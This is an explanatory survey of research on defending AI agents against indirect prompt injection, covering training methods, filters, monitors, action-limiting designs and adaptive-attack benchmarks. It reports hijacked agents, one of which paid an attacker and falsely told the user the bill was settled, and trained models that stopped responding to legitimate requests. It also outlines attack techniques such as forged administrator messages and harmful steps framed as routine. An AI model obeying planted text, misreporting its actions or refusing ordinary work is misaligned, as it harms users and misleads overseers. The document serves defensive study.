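In each test case, the benchmark places the attacker's text somewhere the agent will read it, such as a file containing a bill. One short program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker succeeded. The benchmark does not use a language model as the judge because a planted instruction that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

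If the agent pays the user's bill but also sends money to the attacker, the attack counts as a success and the case counts as a failure for utility under attack. The agent also attempts the 97 user tasks without any attack, which gives its ordinary utility.

### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an early operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Later operating systems gave programs different levels of privilege, and the paper proposes the same for instructions. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the more privileged source. The developer's standing instructions rank highest, followed by the user's messages and then anything a tool returns.

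The model has to learn this ranking from examples. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the 2024 work used three levels and trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conversations in which instructions from different levels conflicted. Training first taught the model to imitate correct answers, then rewarded answers that people preferred. The 2026 paper extends the ranking to five levels and penalises violations near the top more heavily during training.

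Models also learn this ranking from ordinary training data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that they see huge numbers of conversations in which the assistant obeys the system message, so they come to trust system messages more than tool output. Correct labelling is therefore essential, because if an agent's software loads saved notes as a system message, an instruction that an attacker planted in those notes gets the developer's authority.

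The rule is also harder to apply than it sounds, because the model has to work out that the manager never authorised a deposit. The manager asked for a printer and didn't mention deposits, so an instruction to pay one doesn't openly contradict the request.

### Separating instructions from data

*The Instruction Hierarchy* trains a model to rank sources in an ordinary conversation. *StruQ* (2024) changes the input format to put instructions and data in separate fields, much like a parameterised database query.

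1. A program in front of the model puts the trusted instruction in one field and the outside text in another, with reserved markers between them.
2. A filter deletes any copies of those markers from the outside text, so an attacker can't forge a boundary.
3. The developers take a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions and teach it to follow only those in the instruction field. Some training examples have an extra instruction in the data field, and the correct answer ignores it.

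StruQ found that such models resisted a wide range of human-written attacks with little loss of utility, but were less resistant to attacks optimised by an algorithm. The filter guarantees that no reserved markers get through, but the model still has to respect the boundary they mark. The experiments by Ye and colleagues show that this is difficult because text can imitate a trusted source without copying any marker.

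### Preference training

*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the separate fields and the filter but trains the model on pairs of desirable and undesirable answers, so that it learns what to avoid as well as what to do. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the instruction asks for a recipe for the dish named in the data. The data field contains "Omelette" followed by a planted question about the origins of yoga. The desirable answer $y_w$ is an omelette recipe, and the undesirable answer $y_l$ is a history of yoga.

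In training, the developers minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,r(y_w)-r(y_l)\,]\bigr),\qquad r(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the whole input, $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives its probability under the original model. The score $r(y)$ is therefore positive if training has made the answer $y$ more likely. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. At the start the two models are identical, so both scores are 0 and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.693$. If training doubles the probability of the recipe and halves that of the yoga answer, the difference between the scores becomes $\log 4$ and, with $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls to about 0.626.

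This objective rewards the gap between the two answers, and the planted instructions in the training data can be harmless. The developers can therefore generate as many examples as they like from an ordinary question-and-answer dataset. About 90% of SecAlign's examples only add a second instruction to the data. The rest also include a fake answer to the first instruction, so that the planted one looks like the next turn of the conversation. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) notes that SecAlign reported near-zero attack success rates for both handwritten attacks and text optimised against the model. It then shows that attacks built around a model's architecture could break the defence.

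SecAlign also caused a problem that its first tests missed. Its training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model could learn to ignore whatever instruction came last. When an agent has a long system message followed by the user's request, the last instruction is often the request. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained this way gave no response to a request to adjust a rent payment.

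They moved about half of the planted instructions to the start of the data and switched to using the original model's own answers as training examples so that the model wouldn't also have to learn another model's style. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. WASP is a benchmark of web tasks, and SEP tests whether a model follows an extra instruction placed in its data.

| Training | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | WASP utility | SEP attack success |
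|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 14.7% | 62.2% | 99.7% |
| Planted text always last, own answers | 15.5% | 0% | 48.6% | 4.0% |
| Position varied, own answers | 84.5% | 1.9% | 59.5% | 4.0% |
| Position varied, GPT-5's answers | 57.7% | 7.7% | 59.5% | 36.2% |

The model in the second row had the best attack success result on AgentDojo, resisting every attack, but it could do only about a quarter of the work that the undefended model did. Surprisingly, the last row shows that answers from a stronger model gave worse protection than the model's own answers.

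Both methods come from a time when fixed attacks easily broke most models. They remain useful because their developers published the training recipes, which companies rarely do in full.

### Training against an attacker

StruQ and SecAlign train models on a few simple kinds of planted instruction. Adversarial training involves attacking the current model, saving the attacks that work and training the model to complete the user's task despite them. This changes the model's weaknesses, so the search for attacks has to start again.

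*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's work on defending Gemini. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind trains Gemini on a broad variety of attacks because models trained on handwritten attacks may not resist new ones. It now rewards its automated attacker for finding a different way to manipulate the model, but not for rewording an old attack.

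*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI automated both attack and defence through self-play between an attacking model and several defending models.

1. The software picks a task, a defending model, an attacker's goal and a place to put the attack, such as one search result or the body of an email.
2. The attacking model writes drafts and tries them on the defender. It sees how the defender reacted and revises them.
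3. The software checks the final version and gives the attacker no reward if it broke the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider couldn't touch.
4. The defender meets the final attack in the middle of its task. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
5. Training updates both models.

Because the defender also has to finish its task, it can't earn a full score by refusing everything. As the defender learns to resist one technique, the attacker has to find another. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of techniques. Adding many defenders with different weaknesses pushed the attacker to learn the weaknesses of each. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed models and tried each successful attack on the other eight models, many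 of the attacks failed.

OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it used for the same stage of training its main models. It then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also tested GPT-5.6 on entire datasets and a field of work, agentic coding, that it had left out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best. It also resisted 95.9% of a set of attacks that imitate the model's reasoning. GPT-5.1, which was trained to follow the instruction hierarchy but not to resist attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors, resisted 5.2% of that set.

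GPT-5.6's improvement on unfamiliar tasks suggests that it learned more than a list of known attacks. But the same attacking model wrote many of the training and test attacks, so the gain on those tests may partly reflect familiarity with the kinds of attacks that model writes. As an outside check, people wrote the attacks in a 2025 competition, and none of these counted as successful against GPT-5.6 after the researchers corrected one grading error.

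GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine business that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item to sell at that price and cancel another customer's order. The attack on the live system used false details that made a message seem to come from a trusted administrator. Identity verification can help against this kind of attack, because requiring the administrator's messages to be signed would have exposed the forgery.

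Smaller projects have produced smaller gains. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained web agents against attackers that learned alongside them, then tested the agents against a stronger attacker model not used in training. Training raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 23.0% to 30.7%. Without an attack, the original agent completed 74.9%. Nearly all of the gain came in the first of three training rounds.

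*SecPO* (2026) reports that its adversarial training cut attack success rates by an order of magnitude. Many of the attacks that still worked presented the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. On one benchmark, the agent still completed the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks. A seller would be using the same approach by describing the deposit as the shop's normal way to reserve a printer, and the manager would still get a printer.

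### When more attacks made a worse defence

Adversarial training needs successful attacks, but an experiment from November 2026 suggests that a tool that finds more of them does not necessarily produce a stronger model. A team from KTH in Stockholm, Zhejiang University and the University of Waterloo ran the experiment, which Zorz (2026) describes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

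The researchers compared PISmith (Yin, Geng and colleagues, *PISmith*, 2026) with RL-Hammer (*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, 2025), two attack tools that learn by trial and error. Both tools attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same 560 practice tasks. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither copy had been trained on.

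| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked, worst of three attacks | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The researchers attribute the gap at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that its task is already finished, it tends to repeat it. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but these compared wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist little else. By the researchers' own measure, both collections stopped gaining much variety early on.

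The defence system PIPETTE sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacking tool an extra reward for using a new one. It also trains the agent to ask, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. This check addresses a common side effect of adversarial training, in which agents learn to give up whenever they see suspicious data. In tests on AgentDojo, ready-made attacks succeeded against PIPETTE's two small models in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers that revised their text about 250 times succeeded on at most 4 of the 40 test tasks against any of three models. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before training.

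The comparison between the two collections is small. If the two results came from independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 19 against 11 about one time in ten. The researchers also chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the untrained model, so 47.5% does not estimate how often an agent would fall for attacks in general. The two tools also differ in more than variety. However, the larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four setups tested, which supports the explanation.

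Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added machine-generated attacks, most of them built on two templates, to a model's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also report Anthropic's finding that early versions of one of its models, after learning to spot planted instructions in tool results, became more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted in.

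A developer's claim to have trained an agent on thousands of successful attacks therefore means little without a count of the techniques behind them.

### Marking, scanning and checking

Companies that can't retrain a model can add defences around it. The simplest is to mark untrusted text by putting special delimiters around everything a tool returns and telling the model to ignore any instructions between them. A related method repeats the user's request after each tool result, so that the request is always recent. AgentDojo tested both on GPT-4o in 2024. Several defences in its tests made the agent better at ordinary tasks, presumably because they drew attention back to the user's request. But according to the paper, repetition probably wouldn't stop an attacker who knew about it, since planted text can also tell the model to disregard later instructions.

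Marking asks the same model that might be fooled to protect itself. A classifier is a separate model that reads each tool result and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software removes the text or stops the agent. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, and false alarms add up over a long task. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages and the agent reads twenty, the chance of at least one false alarm is

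$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%.$$

The detector in AgentDojo's tests stopped the agent at the first alarm. It cut the attack success rate to 8%, but its false alarms significantly reduced utility.

Attacks are also rare among the pages most agents read. If one page in 10,000 contains a planted instruction and the classifier catches every attack, a 1% false alarm rate still produces about a hundred false alarms for each real attack.

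An output monitor compares each tool call the agent proposes with the user's request and blocks the call if the two don't fit. If the monitor doesn't read the web page, instructions on the page can't influence it directly. In the printer purchase, however, it would have only a request for a printer under $300 and a proposed payment of $280, described as a deposit on a printer. To detect the attack, it would need the source of the account number, which labelling designs such as CaMeL and FIDES record. A monitor that also reads the page has more information, but instructions on the page might influence it too.

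Monitors can also block the wrong action. Willison (2026) describes a case in which the classifier that approves a coding agent's actions let the agent start a malicious program. When the agent noticed the problem and tried to stop the program, the classifier blocked it. The agent had not followed a planted instruction, so this was not an ordinary injection. Willison advises running such agents in an isolated environment with limited network access and no passwords or keys.

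In AgentDojo's 2024 tests, the best result came from limiting the agent's tools. Before reading any outside text, the model chose which tools it needed and lost access to the rest, which cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. This defence can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the cases. In the printer purchase, for example, the agent would still have a payment tool because the manager wants to buy something.

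The defences also overlap. Damianakis and Psounis report that Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, removed 7.3% of the distinct vulnerabilities found by a test system called ASPIRE, while a detector called PI-Guard removed 12.5%. Neither reduced the number of attack methods that worked in at least one case.

### What a score near zero shows

In 2024, an attack success rate near zero on AgentDojo was impressive because undefended models did so badly. Today's models often resist most of its attacks with no added defence. When Damianakis and Psounis ran AgentDojo's standard attack, it succeeded in 4.1% of cases on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 10.4% on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. An older test of undefended GPT-4o-mini, with a somewhat different setup, gave a success rate of 30.7%. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks across seven web agents. *GPT-Red* (2026),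 OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper, states that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests.

A defence tested on such a model has few successful attacks left to prevent. The 4.1% for Haiku represents 4 successes in 97 cases. If a new filter cut that to 1, the difference could easily be luck, and even a reduction to zero would leave it unclear how much of the drop was due to the filter. A useful report therefore gives the same model's score without the defence, and its utility in both conditions. Utility is needed because the version of Llama that ignored its users also scored zero.

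A low score does show that a model resists well-known wordings, which is worth having. Many attackers will copy text that they find online, and a model that obeys it is unsafe to use for almost anything. The score says much less about other techniques. Let $R_c$ be the share of cases in which a model withstands the best attack of class $c$. If researchers test only the classes in $S$, a subset of all classes $C$, then

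$$\min_{c\in S}R_c\ \ge\ \min_{c\in C}R_c,$$

so the weakest result in the test can only flatter the model. Damianakis and Psounis use a taxonomy with six classes of attack, and the benchmarks that researchers usually rely on cover between two and four of them. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, note that many defences that looked effective at first turned out to be less robust on more varied data and attacks. The next tests to look for are those in which attackers revise their text, and there the success rates are far higher.

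Testing a defence on new questions doesn't show whether it works against new kinds of attack. *TRACER* (2026) trained a model on one set of maths problems and tested it on another, but both sets used the same families of attack. The paper therefore limits its claim to attacks that are known or belong to a known family.

The attacker's goals matter as much as the wording of the injected instructions. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) points out that a test may try many instructions for a few goals and miss other harmful results. An attacker might want the agent to do almost everything the user asked but change one fact. Scoring rules can also hide partial harm. One attacker goal in AgentDojo was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. Its success rate was 0%, although GPT-4o often did one of the two.

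The number of test cases can also give false confidence. AgentDojo's 949 cases reuse the same wording with different tasks and goals, so they are far from independent, and a model that has memorised that wording could pass them all. A result of no successful attacks therefore doesn't show that the true success rate is below about 0.3%, as the rule of thumb for failure rates would imply for 949 independent trials.

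## The same defences against attackers who adapt

A seller whose hidden sentence fails can rewrite it and try again. But developers often test a defence only against fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test should use the strongest attacker available, one who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Such tests are normal in computer security.

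According to *AutoDojo*, many defences for image classifiers did well against fixed attacks, then failed in 2018 when researchers adapted the attacks to them. In 2020 another team broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, so a developer's own adaptive test can also be too weak.

### How small chances add up

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

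$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=1\%$ and $k=100$, this is about 63%. A seller can get a hundred tries by rewriting the text a hundred times or by leaving the same text on a page that a hundred agents read.

Real tries are not independent, because some situations are harder to attack than others. Researchers therefore also measure attack resistance after $k$ tries, the share of scenarios in which none of the first $k$ tries succeeds. If a try in scenario $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, and there are $n$ scenarios, the expected resistance is

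$$R_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k.$$

This falls towards zero if every scenario is slightly vulnerable, but levels off if some are immune.

Narisetty and colleagues quote results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, against an automated attacker that adapted its text in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every try had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The results fit much better if 37% of the scenarios were immune and each try in the others had a 7.5% chance, which would give 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures of scenarios would fit too, but the pattern suggests that the model was fairly easy to attack in some situations and very hard to attack in others, which the single-try rate alone doesn't show.

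An attack's success also depends on where the agent works. VentureBeat reports that an attack on the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Verified identity can reduce how often an attacker can try an attack on a live system. If a review site gives each customer one account, a seller can't post a hundred versions of a malicious review to see which one works. But the seller can set up an agent on the same model, test versions on it in private and post only the one that succeeded.

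### Twelve defences in 2025

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Ten were meant to stop injected instructions and two to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. Most had reported attack success rates near zero.

In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes some text, tests it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write the next version. The researchers used several kinds of program, and also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work.

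| Defence against injection | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

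The success rate of the fixed attacks in *AgentDojo* had been as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. The tenth defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether text distracts a model from repeating a secret word. The attack evaded detection every time and made the model do a different task about as accurately as an undefended model would.

People did better than the programs. On a subset of scenarios and defences, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded in every case. They found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting alone.

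These attackers had advantages that a dishonest seller would lack. When attacking a filter, for example, the program was given a measure of how confident the filter was about each attempt. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not limit the effort, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken. They also followed each defence's original test, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. StruQ's test, for instance, only required the attacker to make the model print a chosen phrase. But the results show that a score near zero on fixed attacks is almost useless for predicting how a defence will do against a determined attacker.

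### Thirteen models in a public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. The competition tested the models themselves, with the providers' added filters switched off where possible. The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. They attacked agents that used tools such as online shops and medical records, wrote software or operated a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user didn't reveal it.

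Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least, with 8.5%. These rates understate the risk from a persistent attacker, because they count every draft a participant tried, and an attacker needs only one success. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini in all 37.

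Successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts. The success rate didn't fall even after about 12,000 attempts on Opus, whereas it would have fallen if the participants had been using up a limited stock of weaknesses.

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Someone who can break the most resistant model can therefore often break weaker ones with the same text. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), worked on Opus. One template needed only minor changes to work in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

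More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and the success rate of attacks against it was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think the way a developer trains its models matters more than capability.

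The participants could see the whole conversation up to the attack and knew which action they had to cause. A seller on the open web doesn't know what the manager asked for or which tools the agent has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get one chance to influence an agent. They ran each attempt only once, and an attack that worked once didn't always work again.

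### A cheap attacker against ten defences

*AutoDojo* tests defences against a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence is in place and sees only how many times each attack text succeeded. A language model writes a new version of the text, the benchmark tries it on several user requests, and the model uses the number of successes to revise it. The model gets six revisions. The same text has to work for different requests because a real attacker wouldn't know what each user had asked for.

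The table shows the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, across 389 cases.

| Defence | Approach | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
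| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Limits actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | Limits actions | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Limits actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

Some adaptive rates are lower than the fixed ones because the benchmark requires the attacker to write a new attack. A real attacker could reuse the fixed attack if it worked better, so the higher of the two rates is the fairer guide to the risk.

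PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let more than a quarter of the adaptive ones succeed, and it reduced the agent's utility by about a third. Adaptive attacks also get past it when the agent runs on newer models, though less often. With PIGuard protecting an agent on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, no fixed attack succeeded, but 8.2% of adaptive ones did.

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, a lower rate than against GPT-4o-mini with any defence except CaMeL.

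PIGuard's 28% here is much lower than the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached. The two tests differ in several ways, including the effort the attacker could make. Allowing twelve revisions instead of six raised the rate only to 30.8%. Showing the attacker the filter's scores lowered it to 23.4%, because the attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote text that the agent was less likely to obey. The benchmark's developers ran each test only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

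### Requests that leave the action open

These results depend heavily on how much the user leaves to outside content. The table gives the success rates of AutoDojo's adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini for fully specified requests, parameter-open requests (which leave a detail open) and action-open requests (which leave the action itself open).

| Defence | Fully specified | Parameter-open | Action-open |
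|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

Filters look for text that reads like an order to the agent. If the manager tells the agent to do everything on a to-do list, an attacker can add an ordinary item whose wording doesn't set it apart from the genuine ones. Something similar can happen when the user leaves only a detail open. In one run, a user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. PIGuard removed the fixed attack from the file but left the adaptive version, which looked like a normal bill with a different account number. The agent paid the attacker and told the user it had settled the bill.

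The action-open column is based on only 24 cases from four user requests. AgentDyn, the benchmark of open-ended tasks, had 114 such cases from twelve requests. With no defence, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 81.6% of them, compared with 26.1% of the fully specified cases. The pattern held in two of AgentDyn's three task collections but not in the third, perhaps because the agent there read much the same material whatever the user had asked.

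The designs that limit actions don't show the steep rise in the last column, partly because Progent and DRIFT often restrict the agent to reading when a request names no action. That stops the attacker, but presumably also stops the agent from doing what is on the list.

A manager can lower the risk by giving specific instructions. "Buy this model from this shop for under $300" leaves an attacker fewer ways to influence the purchase than "order whatever the office wiki says we need".

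### A second test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues designed an attack on the language model that updates Progent's rules. They planted text that presented the harmful action as a routine step someone had already approved, hoping the model would add it to the permitted actions.

They used a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules, and ran the whole test three times.

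| | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the attack, and the result is close to what its developers found with GPT-4o, where their adaptive attacks succeeded in about 0.5% to 4.2% of cases. But Narisetty and colleagues point out that the attack may have been weak. Making the text sound routine may have made the agent less likely to act on it, which would explain why it did worse than the fixed attack. They designed the attack with Progent in mind, but it was not a full adaptive search because they tried only one template and did not revise it after failures.

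One of the three task collections also provides little evidence about Progent, because none of its attacks succeeded even without a defence. Most of its tasks involved reading and summarising, and the small model just answered the user's question. The defended agent also needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task as the undefended one.

### Sixteen agents searching together

By late 2026, models had improved so much that the older attacks rarely worked. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stronger attacker would do better. The Google DeepMind researchers built 100 scenarios in which an agent, partway through a task, reads a tool result containing the attacker's text. The attacker wins if the agent then makes a particular tool call unrelated to the task. In one scenario, the user wants to book a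 tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record blood pressure readings.

Sixteen agents, in eight teams of two, search for attack text that works. Each agent can test 20 versions, for a total of 320 queries. Every test returns a score, with partial credit for results such as calling the right tool with the wrong details. The agents share notes and can see the best attempts so far. In most of the tests, they also have a list of approaches that worked on an older Gemini model.

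The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios each model resisted when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker tested.

| Model under attack | Resisted for 150 queries | Resisted for all 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 1 | 1 |
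| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon is far more resistant than the others, but the number of scenarios broken hadn't levelled off. The attackers broke 13 scenarios in the first 150 queries and another 21 in the next 170. At a constant rate, they would have broken about 13 in those 170. They seem to have improved as they went along, so extra tries helped more than the formula for independent tries implies.

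The attacker's ability made a large difference. Gemini 4 Argon resisted each of three weaker Gemini models in all 100 scenarios for 150 queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73 scenarios when attacked by a copy of itself, but in only 34 when attacked by Gemini 4 Argon. An unchanged defence can therefore score worse once someone releases a better model for attackers to use.

Attackers also improve with experience. In one test, the attacking agents started with an empty list of approaches and added to it after each success. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked this way, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted for 150 queries in only 5 scenarios. Reading the defending model's private reasoning also helped the attacker, but less.

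Two features of the design make these numbers a poor estimate of real harm. First, Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless target actions so that they could measure whether a model ignores instructions from the wrong source separately from whether it recognises a dangerous action. A model that will record a blood pressure reading for a stranger might still refuse to send the stranger money. They argue that an attacker could build a harmful action out of harmless steps, but they did not test this. Second, they switched off the defences that Google normally runs outside the Gemini models.

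In a smaller test, the researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash on 80 AgentDojo cases. The attacks had harmful goals, and Google's outer defences were on. The attacker succeeded in 6 of the 80 cases within 25 queries. In the main scenarios, the same attacker succeeded against the same model about 89% of the time within 150 queries. The gap could come from the outer defences, the harmful goals or the smaller number of queries, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

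### Where the attacks fall short

The best recent models resist many attacks. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks carried over from the public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition.

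These are real gains, since the same kinds of attack worked on every model in the competition. But a competition's attacks are fixed once it ends, and developers also received the successful attacks on their own models to help make later versions more resistant. A low score on the old attacks shows that a new model withstands what people tried on earlier models, but attacks still succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in a third of the newer scenarios.

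Some automated attacks are also weaker than their reputation suggests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compared two methods on 80 AgentDojo cases. One uses a model's internal calculations to choose which fragments of text to change, so it needs a copy of the model. The other has a language model write and revise ordinary sentences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the first method succeeded in about 24% of attempts and the second in about 45%. Choosing the fragments at random worked about as well as using the internal calculations.

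Neither method did well against GPT-5. Text that the first method had produced on small models worked less than 1% of the time. The second method attacked GPT-5 directly and reached a success rate of 4.7%, but it never succeeded on a kind of task that it hadn't practised on. It is therefore much harder to attack a large commercial model after practising on a small free one than after practising on the commercial model itself.

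Even here, repetition helped the attacker. When the researchers ran the second method four separate times, at least one attack succeeded in 30% of cases. The strength of the attacking model also mattered. When GPT-5-mini wrote the text instead of GPT-5, the success rate of attacks meant to work on many tasks fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. A failed attack may therefore reflect a weak attacker more than a strong defence.

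### Comparing training, filters and limits on actions

Training makes the biggest difference to how hard a model is to fool, but it offers no guarantee. Meta-SecAlign's training on simple planted instructions gave almost no protection against an adaptive attacker. Gemini 4 Argon shows that a developer can do far better. Its advantage over the Flash models with the outer defences off has to come from the model itself. But its resistance depends on the attacker's skill and number of tries, and a firm controls neither. Still, training need not make an agent less useful.

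Filters had the worst trade-off between security and usefulness. The ones that stopped most fixed attacks also removed text that the agent needed, and adaptive attackers still got through. Nasr and colleagues also got past several filters used together, but they consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. A firm whose agents read thousands of pages a day will probably meet many of those.

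Designs that limit actions worked best against adaptive attacks, as expected, because their checks don't depend on a page's wording. Across the five models in AutoDojo's main comparison, 0% to 1.8% of adaptive attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it reduced utility by 25 to 51 percentage points compared with no defence. Progent reduced utility by only 3.5 to 10.6 points and let through 0.5% to 7.7% of attacks. For an agent that makes payments, Progent may be the better choice because it preserves more utility, provided the firm can also keep a list of approved payees.

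However, the evidence for these designs comes from tests with weaker attackers. Neither Nasr and colleagues nor Kurakin and colleagues tested any of these designs. AutoDojo allowed the attacker six revisions, and Narisetty and colleagues used one template. A swarm like the one that broke a third of Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios might find mistakes in a policy, or harmful combinations of permitted actions, that a six-step search would miss.

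## Experiments on slanted and false content that gives no instruction

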